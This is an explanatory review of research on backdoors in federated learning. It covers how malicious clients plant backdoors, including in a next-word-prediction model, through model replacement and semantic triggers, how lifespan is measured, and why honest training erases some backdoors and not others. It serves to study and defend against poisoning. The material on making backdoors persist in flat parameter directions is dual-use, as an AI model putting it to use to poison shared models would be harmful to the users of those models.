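# How backdoors in federated learning fade, and whether the fading protects anyone

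## Federated averaging, backdoors and the first measurements of decay

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model on data that stay with separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in parameters to a central server, which combines the changes into the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with mobile devices in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training keyboard and photo apps but is often too private to collect. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

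The server never sees the clients' data, so it has to take their work largely on trust. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and act normally on others. Early experiments showed that backdoors tend to weaken, or decay, once the malicious client stops taking part and honest clients (those that train on their own data as instructed) carry on. Decay is appealing as a defence because it requires no work from the server and no inspection of anyone's data, but some backdoors in those experiments faded much more slowly than others.

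### One round of training

In each round of training, the server samples some of the available clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, plugged in and on wi-fi. Each sampled client downloads the current global model and trains it further on local data, usually with a few passes of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters slightly to reduce error on small batches of examples. The server then collects the clients' updates, combines them and applies the result to the global model. Avent and colleagues report that training on mobile devices typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds to converge.

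The usual rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed along with the method itself. Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the global model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of sampled clients, and $w^k_{t+1}$ for the parameters that client $k$ ends up with after its local training. The client's update is the difference $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$, and the new global model is

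$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,\Delta_k ,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n_{S_t}$ is the total over all the sampled clients. A client with twice as much data therefore gets twice the weight. Security researchers often drop this weighting and give each of the $m$ sampled clients an equal share, $1/m$. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, use the equal-share version and give the reason for it: under the original rule a malicious client could overstate the size of its dataset and so buy itself more influence.

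Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, the averaged network performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either of the original two. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, with every sampled client beginning the round from the same $w_t$.

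Client sampling limits how often an attacker can send updates through any one client. When the clients are millions of phones, Avent and colleagues expect each phone to take part in a given training task only once. When the clients are two to a hundred organisations, the same one may take part in every round. An attacker who compromises a single phone therefore probably has one round in which to attack, while an attacker who compromises a hospital could have hundreds.

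The clients' data also differ, usually by a lot. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences by whether they lie in the labels (hospitals that specialise in different diseases), the inputs (phones that photograph cities or countryside) or the amount of data. These differences slow training. In one test, McMahan and colleagues gave most clients images of only two of the ten handwritten digits, and FedAvg needed 350 rounds to reach 99% accuracy. With the same local training settings, it needed 34 rounds when they shuffled the images before distributing them.

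Most simulations create the unevenness by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter controls how lopsided the mixes are (lower means more lopsided). Dao and colleagues found that papers on federated backdoors used values from 0.2 to 0.9, which is one reason their results are hard to compare. The unevenness also determines whether any honest client in a given round holds data that resemble the attacker's chosen inputs.

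### Triggers and scores

A trigger is the feature of an input that activates a backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artificial triggers, which someone has to add to the input, from semantic triggers, which are natural features of it. A white square added to the corner of an image is an artificial trigger, and the green color of a car is a semantic one.

An attacker using an artificial trigger needs access twice, once during training and again when the model is in use, to stamp the pattern on the input. A semantic trigger can remove the need for the second access. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a road-sign recogniser that mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Every car running the model would misread that advertisement wherever it appeared, without further action by the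 attacker. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) cites work on centrally trained models in which eyeglasses or scarves served as triggers, but describes such triggers as largely unexplored in federated systems whose servers use aggregation rules designed to resist malicious updates.

Semantic triggers also complicate decay because honest clients may well have photographs of green cars, correctly labelled as cars, though they are unlikely to have photographs with a small white square in the corner.

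Researchers score a backdoored model on two things. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output; main-task accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants both to be high, since a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs is unlikely to reach users. Fenaux and colleagues write this as a single training objective,

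$$\min \sum_{(x,y) \in d} L(x,y) + \sum_{(x',y') \in b} L(x',y'),$$

in which $L$ is the model's error on an example, $d$ is a set of ordinary examples with correct labels, and $b$ is a set of triggered examples with the attacker's labels. One caution about reading the ASR is that its floor need not be zero. If the attacker's label is "bird" and a tenth of the test images really are birds, a model with no backdoor at all can score about 10%.

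The rounds in which malicious clients submit poisoned updates make up the attack window. Its shape varies from paper to paper. Dao and colleagues distinguish single-shot attacks, confined to one round, from attacks that recur at fixed intervals and from attacks that continue throughout a longer window. Decay is whatever happens to the ASR after the window closes. (One common way to put a number on it is the backdoor's lifespan, the count of rounds for which the ASR stays above some threshold.)

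### Why a single poisoned update gets diluted

Suppose the server samples ten clients, weights them equally, and one of them is malicious. The global model then moves by

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_{10}\right).$$

Suppose client 10 is malicious and planting its backdoor takes a shift of $b$ in the parameters. It trains on triggered examples until its own copy has the backdoor, then submits $\Delta_{10} = b$. Even if the other nine updates don't affect the backdoor, averaging moves the global model only $b/10$ towards the attacker's. The backdoor's effect may be less than a tenth as strong, because a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its parameters, and a small step can leave every prediction unchanged. The next round starts from this averaged model, quite possibly with ten honest clients.

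Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach, and found that an attacker who uses it must be selected often and still makes slow progress. Their alternative is model replacement, in which the malicious client enlarges its update before submitting it, so that averaging shrinks it back to roughly the intended size. For this to work cleanly, the honest updates must mostly cancel out. They tend to do so late in training, when the model has already learned what the clients' data have in common and each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client. The new global model is then close to the one the attacker trained, and it still performs its main task because the attacker included ordinary, correctly labelled examples in the training.

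Model replacement depends on the fact that plain FedAvg doesn't limit the size of an update. In single-shot tests by Dao and colleagues, enlarged updates produced an ASR of 99.4% on photographs and 87.6% on handwritten characters under plain FedAvg. When the server capped the size of each update, the ASR fell to 0.0% and 0.5%. The first measurements of decay therefore start from a high ASR that an attacker could reach so easily only because the server had no defence. They are best read as describing how a backdoor fades after it has been implanted at full strength.

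### One client, one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. For the first, they divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, among 100 clients, and the server sampled ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds. The team tried three semantic triggers: green cars (30 images in the dataset), cars with racing stripes (21), and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes (12). They gave all of these images to the attacker, so the honest clients had no examples of the triggers.

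The second task was predicting the next word in a sentence. The clients were 83,293 Reddit users, with an average of 247 posts each, and the server sampled 100 of them per round. The trigger was the beginning of a sentence, and the attacker chose the last word for the model to predict, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

In the single-shot experiments, the server selected one malicious client in one round, and the team tracked the model for 5 rounds before the attack and 95 after it. The ASR rose immediately to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while main-task accuracy was unaffected. An attacker who only poisoned its training data, without enlarging the update, failed to introduce the backdoor, as expected given that averaging dilutes a single client's update. Model replacement also worked with an artificial trigger, a fixed pattern of pixels, while ordinary poisoning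 left the ASR at the 10% expected by chance.

Some backdoors faded faster than others. Among the image triggers, the striped wall did better than the green cars. Among the sentences, backdoors tended to fade sooner if the trigger was a common phrase, such as "like driving", or if the chosen ending was a relatively rare word, such as "Jeep". Even the backdoor with both traits, which the team considered fairly poor, stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

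Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested that green cars are closer to the honest clients' data than striped walls are, so the honest clients' updates are more likely to overwrite the green-car backdoor. Similarly, a common phrase is more likely to appear in other people's posts, followed by other words. An unusual phrase with a common ending gives the network a distinctive signal to learn, and little in the honest data conflicts with it.

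The authors offered this plausible account as a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it is thin. The image triggers differ in more than their closeness to honest data. One is a property of the car, and the attacker had 27 images of it to train on. The other is a property of the background, and the attacker had 9. The team measured the ASR on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out images per trigger, so a quirk in one photograph could noticeably change the result. "Like driving Jeep" has both a common opening and an uncommon ending, so it is hard to tell from that example how much each contributed.

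The honest clients had no green cars, so they could not have corrected the model on those images directly. If overlap with their data erased the backdoor, it must have come from similar images, perhaps cars of other colours. The team added that when honest clients hold images with features similar to the trigger, the attack still succeeds but the model forgets the backdoor faster, which fits the hypothesis.

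The structure of the word-prediction model is a more concrete reason to take overlap seriously. About 94% of its parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word in the vocabulary, and a client updates only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data. If a trigger uses rare words, most honest clients leave those words' embeddings as the attacker set them. The researchers used this to explain why the ASR on images dropped soon after the attack and then rose again, while the ASR on words did not dip. They attributed the dip to the attacker's cautious training, which finds a backdoored model very close to the current global one but surrounded mostly by models without the backdoor. In their account, honest updates first push the global model away from that point, and later training often returns it to a region where the backdoor is present. Because the ASR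 can recover, a low value a few rounds after an attack does not mean that the backdoor has gone for good.

Comparing the speed of decay across the two tasks is harder than it looks, because the server did not adopt the clients' average outright in both. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a version of the rule with an adjustable server step,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k ,$$

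where $N$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. The new model equals the average of the sampled clients' models only if $\eta = N/m$, which is what the example with ten clients assumed. In the image experiments $N$ was 100 and $\eta$ was 1, so each update had a weight of one hundredth, and ten honest clients together moved the model just a tenth of the way towards their average. In the Reddit experiments $\eta$ was 800, and by the same calculation 100 clients moved it about 96% of the way. The attacker compensated for the small weight by enlarging its update. The honest clients who came afterwards did no such thing, and so a round of honest training was a much gentler push in one task than in the other.

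How much a fading ASR protects users depends on when they use the model. Avent and colleagues describe a process in which models under training make no live predictions and reach users only after evaluation and a staged release. A backdoor planted early in that process does harm only if it survives all the remaining rounds, but one planted just before release has hardly any rounds to survive. Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead assume that clients keep updating the model throughout its deployment, and they count an attack as successful if the ASR is high for even a single round. By that standard, a backdoor that lasts 20 rounds has succeeded even if it later fades completely.

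## How the persistence of a backdoor is measured

A claim that a backdoor lasted 20 rounds depends on how far the ASR had to fall before the researchers counted the backdoor as gone, and on when they started counting. Papers differ on both points, and some don't count rounds at all. These choices can change which of two backdoors looks more persistent.

### The lifespan formula

The usual measure is lifespan. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, which presents an attack designed to outlast honest training, define it as

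$$L(\gamma) = \max\{\,t \mid \mathrm{ASR}(w_t) > \gamma\,\} - t_0 ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the threshold, $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, and $t_0$ is the round in which the attacker finishes poisoning. If the attack ends in round 2,000 and the ASR exceeds 50% for the last time in round 2,067, the 50%-lifespan is 67 rounds. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, use the same formula.

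Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) proposed the measure in *Neurotoxin* a year before Dai and Li, also to compare a new attack with older ones. They number the rounds from the first one without the attacker, so they have nothing to subtract, and they set the threshold at 50%. In words, they define the lifespan as the first round in which the ASR drops below the threshold, but their formula follows a different rule and gives the last round in which the ASR is above it.

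If the ASR falls steadily, the two rules differ by one round, but they can differ by much more if it recovers. Suppose the ASR is 90%, 60%, 45%, 55% and 40% in the first five rounds after the attack. The verbal rule gives 3, the first round below 50%, and the formula gives 4, the last round above 50%. If the ASR rose above 50% one last time in round 200, the verbal rule would still give 3, but the formula would give 200. Recoveries have occurred in practice, as with the image backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted, whose ASR dipped soon after the attack and then rose again.

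The formula is the more cautious rule for a defender because it doesn't treat the first dip as the end, but one noisy round can greatly extend the measured lifespan. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in surveillance-video models, found that the ASR after the attack had a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 7 percentage points. A backdoor's ASR might level off at 40% and vary around that level with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the variation is normal and independent from round to round, the ASR will exceed 50% in about one round in twenty. The last such round will typically come about 20 rounds before the end of the experiment, whether the experiment runs for 300 rounds or 3,000. The 50%-lifespan would then mostly reflect the length of the experiment.

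The starting point of the count can also be unclear. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2025) studies backdoors in pre-trained models that clients adapt to a new task. It gives the formula without subtracting $t_0$. Taken literally, this adds the attack window, 200 rounds in some of the tests, to every lifespan. Yet after one 200-round attack, the paper reports a 60%-lifespan of 90 rounds for a backdoor whose ASR had reached 95% by round 30. That figure would make more sense if the count had started when the attack ended.

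Some lifespans are only lower bounds, because the experiment ended before the backdoor faded. Vuillod and colleagues stopped training at round 1,500 and report one lifespan as "more than 1,500". In the standard test that Dao and colleagues propose, training continues for 300 rounds after the attack. One of Dai and Li's backdoors had a 50%-lifespan of 1,106 rounds, which a test of that length could record only as "at least 300".

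### Other measures, and how they can disagree

A simple alternative is to report the ASR at a fixed number of rounds after the attack. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this at 0, 40, 80 and 120 rounds for its own attack, FCBA, which trains on many combinations of fragments of a trigger. On handwritten digits, FCBA still had an ASR of 99.5% after 120 rounds, compared with 64.6% for an older attack that also splits up its trigger. A 50%-lifespan measured over the same 120 rounds couldn't have separated the two attacks, because both still had an ASR above 50% at the end.

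Lachnit and Karame report the mean ASR over the rounds after the attack, alongside the lifespan. The mean uses the whole curve, but it depends heavily on how many rounds it covers. Suppose one backdoor has an ASR of 90% for 100 rounds and then drops to 10%, while another makes the same drop after 50 rounds. Over 300 rounds, their means are 37% and 23%. Over 4,000 rounds, the length of the post-attack phase in many of their tests, the means are 12% and 11%, although one backdoor lasted twice as long.

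This probably explains a mismatch in their results. When they raised the honest clients' momentum, a setting that carries part of each training step over into the next, the highest mean ASR after the attack fell by 0.3 to 7.9 percentage points across four attacks, while the longest 50%-lifespan fell by 47% to 85%.

Kaur and colleagues use three further measures:

- the number of rounds until the ASR falls below a level and stays there;
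- the total number of rounds in which the ASR is above a level, consecutive or not;
- the number of rounds until the ASR becomes stable, meaning that its standard deviation over ten rounds falls below a tolerance such as 5 percentage points.

In the five-round example above, the ASR settles below 50% in round 5 and is above 50% in three rounds. The stability measure covers only how much the ASR changes. A backdoor whose ASR stays at 40% passes the stability test but still works on two in five triggered inputs. Kaur and colleagues note that a stable backdoor can remain active.

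Their results on the first two measures are inconsistent. If the ASR falls below 25% in round 120 and stays there, it can't have been above 25% for more than 120 rounds. But for attacks that poison intermittently under FedAvg, they report averages of 120 rounds to settle below 25% and 336 rounds above it. They may have judged settling on a smoothed curve or on the average of several runs, either of which would hide brief returns above the threshold. They write in their abstract that the backdoor "remains above" the 25% threshold for an average of 336 rounds, which could be misread as an unbroken stretch.

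Even with perfectly clean data, the measures can rank two backdoors in opposite orders. Here are two invented ones, with the ASR recorded every 20 rounds:

| Rounds after the attack | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor A | 95% | 85% | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| Backdoor B | 70% | 48% | 45% | 43% | 42% |

On these readings, A has a 50%-lifespan of 60 rounds and B has one of 20. With a threshold of 30%, A's lifespan is still 60 rounds but B's is at least 100. B also has the higher ASR at round 100, at 42% to A's 10%. A has the higher mean over the five readings, at 53% to B's 50%, but if both backdoors stayed at their final levels for another 100 rounds, B would have the higher mean, at 46% to 32%. B would also pass a stability test first, because its ASR barely changes after round 40, while A's is still falling steeply.

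Backdoor A is more dangerous to users who receive the model 50 rounds after the attack, but B is more dangerous to those who receive it after 100 rounds. With a plot of the whole curve, readers can look up the round that matters to them, which they can't do with a single number.

Changing the ASR threshold also reverses the ranking of attacks in real results. Kaur and colleagues compared intermittent attacks with attacks in every round of the window under FedAvg. Averaged over five settings, the continuous attacks kept the ASR at 50% or more for longer (8 rounds against 3), but the intermittent ones kept it at 25% or more for longer (336 rounds against 301).

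### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Two lifespans are comparable only if they are measured with the same threshold. Dai and Li mostly report 50%-lifespans but switch to 40% when they compare network architectures, so readers can't compare those figures with the others.

The threshold also has to be well above the score of a model with no backdoor, which is about 10% with ten equally common classes. Liu and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, which should bring that score close to zero. In Kaur and colleagues' task, the model only decides whether a video is normal or anomalous, and the attacker wants it to classify dark footage of anomalies as normal. Even an unattacked model will miss some of those anomalies, and fixed thresholds of 20% to 50% don't account for this. Researchers can address this by testing an unattacked model on the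 same triggered inputs and reporting its score.

Backdoors should also start their decay from the same strength. This is hard to arrange, because two backdoors with an ASR of 99% may differ greatly in strength. Vuillod and colleagues ran one attack with windows of 40, 70 and 100 rounds and got final ASRs of 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%. The 60%-lifespan was more than three times as long after the 100-round window as after the 40-round one. A likely reason is that the ASR measures how often the model chooses the attacker's label, but not by what margin. Further poisoning can widen that margin even after nearly every triggered image gets the label, which leaves honest training with more to undo.

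When Vuillod and colleagues lengthened the attack window from 30 to 200 rounds, the ranking of the attacks by lifespan also changed. They recommend long windows, so that every attack reaches full strength before decay begins. This is the right way to test how well a backdoor resists erasure. Short windows are still useful for studying an attacker who has only 30 rounds and so benefits from a backdoor that takes hold quickly. But a longer lifespan in a short-window test may reflect faster planting rather than greater resistance.

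The attacker's effort should also be equal across the attacks being compared. Liu and colleagues gave FCBA 14 malicious clients and the older attack four, with each client poisoning one round. They equalised the total number of altered pixels, but not the number of poisoned rounds. In control runs, the older attack became more persistent when its four clients spread the same amount of poison over 14 rounds, so some of FCBA's advantage probably came from the extra rounds.

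The amount of honest training in a round after the attack varies between experiments. Lachnit and Karame compiled the settings of 15 attack papers. In several of them, honest clients trained at a learning rate of 0.1, but in the Chameleon experiments they trained at 0.005 after the attack. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, so 100 rounds at the lower rate may do much less to erase a backdoor. In the original tests of the A3FL attack, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held it constant, the backdoor's 50%-lifespan shrank by up to 79%.

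The distribution of data among clients can also change which attack lasts longer. In Dai and Li's tests, Neurotoxin had a shorter 50%-lifespan than another attack when the clients' data were mildly uneven (112 rounds against 229), but a longer one when the data were more uneven (230 against 193).

Gaps like these are hard to interpret without knowing how much a lifespan varies between repeated runs. The random seed affects which clients the server samples and the order in which they train on their data, and a lifespan can depend on a single crossing of the threshold. Kaur and colleagues ran each setting five times. Lachnit and Karame fixed their seeds, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed.

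Researchers who repeat their runs should say whether they averaged the lifespans or the ASR curves, because the two methods can give different results. Suppose the ASR stays at 90% for 20 rounds in one run and for 200 rounds in another, then drops to zero in both. The average of the two 50%-lifespans is 110 rounds. But if the researchers average the curves first, the average ASR is 90% until round 20 and 45% until round 200, which gives a 50%-lifespan of only 20 rounds.

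Decay is also harder to measure when an attack optimises its trigger. A3FL adjusts a small patch in every round of the attack to suit the current model. If researchers keep adjusting the patch after the malicious clients have left, the ASR no longer measures only what remains of the backdoor, because a well-optimised patch can fool a network without a backdoor. To measure decay, they need to freeze the trigger when the attack ends. An attacker who can still download the model might well keep improving the patch. To find out how much the old backdoor contributes in that case, researchers would have to optimise a patch against an unattacked model as well and compare the results.

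The test inputs also have to be realistic and new to the model. Dao and colleagues found that the published A3FL code allowed pixel values outside the valid range, and that the attack became much less effective when they corrected this. They also report that Zhang and colleagues tested the Neurotoxin backdoor on the same data used to plant it. Some of its measured persistence could therefore come from the model memorizing those examples, which might not carry over to new inputs with the same trigger.

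## Why honest training erases a backdoor, and when it does not

Researchers often use "dilute" both for how averaging weakens a poisoned update in the attack round and for how the backdoor fades in later rounds as honest clients train. These effects have different causes. Averaging alone can't remove a backdoor already in the global model, and under some conditions honest training can't either.

### Two effects called dilution

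In the earlier example with ten clients, averaging cut the attacker's shift to a tenth because the other nine models lacked the backdoor. In the next round, however, all ten clients download the shifted model. If none of them changed it, they would send back ten updates of zero, and the server would compute

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}(0 + 0 + \dots + 0) = w_t .$$

The backdoor would be as strong after a thousand such rounds as after one, because the average of ten identical models is the same model.

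Later rounds do not each shrink the backdoor by the same factor again. If they did, the shift would lose 90% of its size per round and practically vanish within three rounds, but even the weak "like driving Jeep" backdoor worked for more than 20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues make aggregation and forgetting easy to confuse by saying in a single sentence that aggregation cancels most of the attacker's contribution and that the model then quickly forgets the backdoor. Liu and colleagues separate the two, describing aggregation as reducing the impact of malicious updates and reserving "dilute" for the effect of later honest updates on the global model.

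A server that filters out suspicious updates can act only on attack rounds, because later rounds of honest training contain nothing malicious to filter. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested two such filters against an attack that made the model misclassify one chosen image. Half the clients in each attack round were malicious. One filter took the median of the clients' values for each parameter, and the other discarded the extreme values before averaging. Neither removed the effect within ten later rounds of only honest updates, even when the second filter discarded 80% of the values.

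Decay therefore depends on whether the honest clients' gradients move the parameters that hold the backdoor, and on how far they move them.

### A linear model of decay

Let $F(w)$ be the honest loss, the model's average error on the honest clients' data, and let $w^*$ be parameters at which it is at a minimum. Suppose an attack leaves the model at $w^* + d$, where the displacement $d$ carries the backdoor. For now, treat the honest clients as one client that trains by plain gradient descent. Each step changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla F(w)$, where $\nabla F$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is now the client's learning rate rather than the server's.

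At $w^*$ the gradient is zero. A short distance away, it is approximately $Hd$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. Substituting this into the training step gives

$$d_{s+1} = d_s - \eta H d_s = (I - \eta H)\,d_s ,$$

where $s$ counts training steps and $I$ is the identity matrix.

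The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigendirections, along which it acts as simple multiplication by a number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue measures curvature. If $\lambda$ is large, the honest loss rises steeply as the model moves away from the minimum in that direction. If $\lambda$ is zero, the loss is flat there, and the model can move without any effect on its honest performance (at least to this order of approximation). Each step multiplies the part of $d$ along an eigendirection by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so its half-life in steps is

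$$s_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\eta\lambda)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\eta\lambda}$$

when $\eta\lambda$ is small. The table gives half-lives for a learning rate of 0.1. The last column assumes 14 local steps per round, which is what results when 100 clients share 50,000 images and each makes two passes through its 500 images in full batches of 64. The eigenvalues are illustrative.

| Eigenvalue | Displacement left after one step | Half-life in steps | Half-life in rounds |
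|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 69 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 693 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 99.99% | 6,931 | 495 |
| 0 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

A real backdoor probably has parts in many directions. If it had equal parts in directions with eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0, honest training would remove nearly all of the first part within 50 steps and half of the second after 693 steps, but it would not remove any of the third, however long it ran. The total displacement would shrink quickly at first, then slowly, and then stop shrinking.

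Kaur and colleagues conclude from their video experiments that honest aggregation alone cannot remove embedded backdoors. The linear model supports only a weaker claim, that honest aggregation does not always remove them. A backdoor that is still active when an experiment ends might lie in a flat direction, or in one that curves so slightly that a few hundred rounds barely weaken the backdoor.

### The same model with many clients

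Sun and colleagues derive the federated version. They define the effect of an attack as the difference between the actual global model and the one that training would have produced if the malicious clients had behaved honestly. The model therefore doesn't have to be at a minimum when the attack happens. With equal weights for the $m$ sampled clients, their result for rounds without an attacker is

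$$\delta_t \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_t}\left[\prod_{i}\left(I - \eta H_{k,i}\right)\right]\delta_{t-1} ,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the difference after round $t$ and $H_{k,i}$ is the Hessian of client $k$'s loss at its local step $i$. Each client shrinks the displacement in its own copy, one step at a time, and the server averages what is left.

The displacement survives intact only if it lies in directions that are flat for every sampled client at every step. Sun and colleagues tested whether this happens on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. In each attack round, five of the ten participating clients were malicious. They estimated $H\delta$, which measures how strongly honest training pushes back against the displacement, in the round after each of ten attacks. After the attack in round 5 it was 3.56, and the misclassification disappeared quickly. After the other nine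 attacks it was between 0.00 and 0.07, and the misclassification lasted until the next attack. When they changed the attack to favour flatter directions, the figure for round 5 fell to 1.06 and that attack lasted longer.

These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that the directions were flat. The longest gap between attacks was 16 rounds, or roughly 300 local steps, and the learning rate was 0.01. By the half-life formula, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.2 would keep more than half its displacement over that gap. The one attack that faded quickly was also the earliest, made when the network had barely begun to learn, so the stage of training may explain part of the contrast. The attack also involved particular mislabelled images rather than a trigger, although the derivation doesn't assume anything about the attacker's goal.

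When clients have different data, averaging also dilutes an honest client's repair, just as it dilutes a malicious client's attack. Suppose a direction has an eigenvalue of 1 for all ten clients in a round. With 14 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, each client leaves $0.9^{14}$, or 23%, of the displacement, so the round removes 77% of it. If the direction is equally curved for one client but flat for the other nine, the average of one copy at 23% and nine at 100% is 92%, so the round removes only 8%. Even if that one client trained until it had erased the backdoor from its own copy, the global model would lose just 10% of the displacement.

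The server step in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments was only a tenth of a full one, which also slowed the repair. Even if all ten honest clients had removed all of the displacement from their copies, each round would have removed only 10% of what remained in the global model, giving a half-life of 6.6 rounds.

### Where the approximation fails

The derivation treats the Hessian as roughly constant between the attacked and unattacked models, which is reasonable only if the displacement is small. Model replacement can produce a large displacement. The backdoored model may then be close to a different minimum of the honest loss, in which case honest training will lead there instead of back to $w^*$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' explanation for the image backdoors that dipped and recovered depends on this kind of uneven loss surface. If each part of the displacement only shrank, there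 would be no obvious reason for a recovery.

The approximation also requires moderate learning rates. If $\eta\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum, so the displacement changes sign as it shrinks. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, the displacement grows. It can also grow if the honest loss curves downwards in some direction, as it may before the model reaches a minimum.

Even when the formula describes the parameters well, the ASR doesn't follow the same curve, because a classifier's prediction changes only when a different class gets the highest score. Suppose the model predicts the attacker's class as long as the displacement along one direction is greater than 1. A backdoor with an initial displacement of 2 works for one half-life, and one with an initial displacement of 8 works for three, although both start with an ASR of 100%. Each doubling of the initial displacement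 therefore makes the backdoor last one more half-life, which fits the longer lifespans that Vuillod and colleagues measured after longer attack windows. Different inputs will cross their thresholds at different times, so the ASR may stay high for a while, drop over some number of rounds, and level off near zero while part of the displacement is still in the parameters.

Some backdoors also tolerate changes to the model's parameters better than others. Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature of the backdoor loss, the model's error on the attacker's examples, by computing its Hessian just after the attack. In their tests on CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary attack had the largest top eigenvalue and the shortest lifespan, while their Neurotoxin attack had lower curvature and lasted longer. High curvature in the honest loss means that training pushes the parameters back quickly, and high curvature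 in the backdoor loss means that a given push does more damage to the backdoor. Low curvature in both losses therefore helps a backdoor last.

Finally, the ASR depends on the whole model, not only on the displacement $\delta$. Honest training keeps changing the parameters that the attacked and unattacked models share. If these changes alter the internal features that the backdoor relies on, the backdoor can stop working even though $\delta$ has hardly shrunk. Sun and colleagues assume that these changes matter less than the displacement, which is more plausible late in training than early on.

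### Weight decay acts on flat directions

Many clients train with weight decay, a penalty that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. With a coefficient $\rho$, it adds $\rho w$ to the gradient at each step. The attacked and unattacked models both shrink, and so does the difference between them. Along an eigendirection, the factor per step becomes

$$1 - \eta(\lambda + \rho) ,$$

which is below 1 even if $\lambda$ is zero. A direction that is flat for the honest loss is no longer permanently safe for a backdoor.

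The effect can be slow. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.0005, 14 local steps per round and no momentum, each step removes 0.005% of the displacement in a flat direction. At that rate, the displacement takes 13,863 steps, or about 990 rounds, to halve.

Lachnit and Karame use these settings as defaults, but with a momentum of 0.9. Momentum adds up successive pushes in the same direction, and weight decay in a flat direction is a steady push. If each client starts a round with no accumulated momentum, as in their equations, 14 steps have the effect of about 71 plain ones, and the half-life falls to around 200 rounds. (Their experiments, which the next section covers, found that stronger weight decay considerably shortened the life of several backdoors.)

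A falling learning rate slows the erasure of a backdoor. Lachnit and Karame reduce the rate by 0.1% per round in most of their tests. If it is 0.1 when the attacker leaves, all later rounds combined, however many there are, have only as much effect as 1,000 rounds at that rate. Without momentum, weight decay alone would then remove at most about half of the displacement in a flat direction.

### Overlap, convergence and spare capacity

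Backdoors tend to fade faster when their triggers resemble the honest clients' data. To see why, suppose a model computes a score $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the input features $x$, and trains on squared error. Its Hessian is the average of $xx^\top$ over the honest examples. If a feature equals 1 in a share $q$ of those examples and 0 in the rest, the curvature along its weight is $q$. Ignoring correlations with other features, a trigger feature that appears in 1% of honest examples has an eigenvalue of 0.01 and a half-life of 693 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. A feature that never appears has an eigenvalue of zero, so honest training does not change its weight.

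In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, most clients never update the embedding of a rare trigger word, so honest training does little to erase a backdoor that depends on it. The "green cars" and "striped wall" backdoors provide weaker evidence of the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues shortened the trigger in an ordinary attack on a word-prediction model from three common words to two and then one, and the 50%-lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 54 and then 32. They argue that honest clients almost always overwrite the embedding of a single common word. But the shorter triggers also required the model to produce the missing words itself, so the backdoors differed in difficulty as well as in how much they overlapped with honest clients' data.

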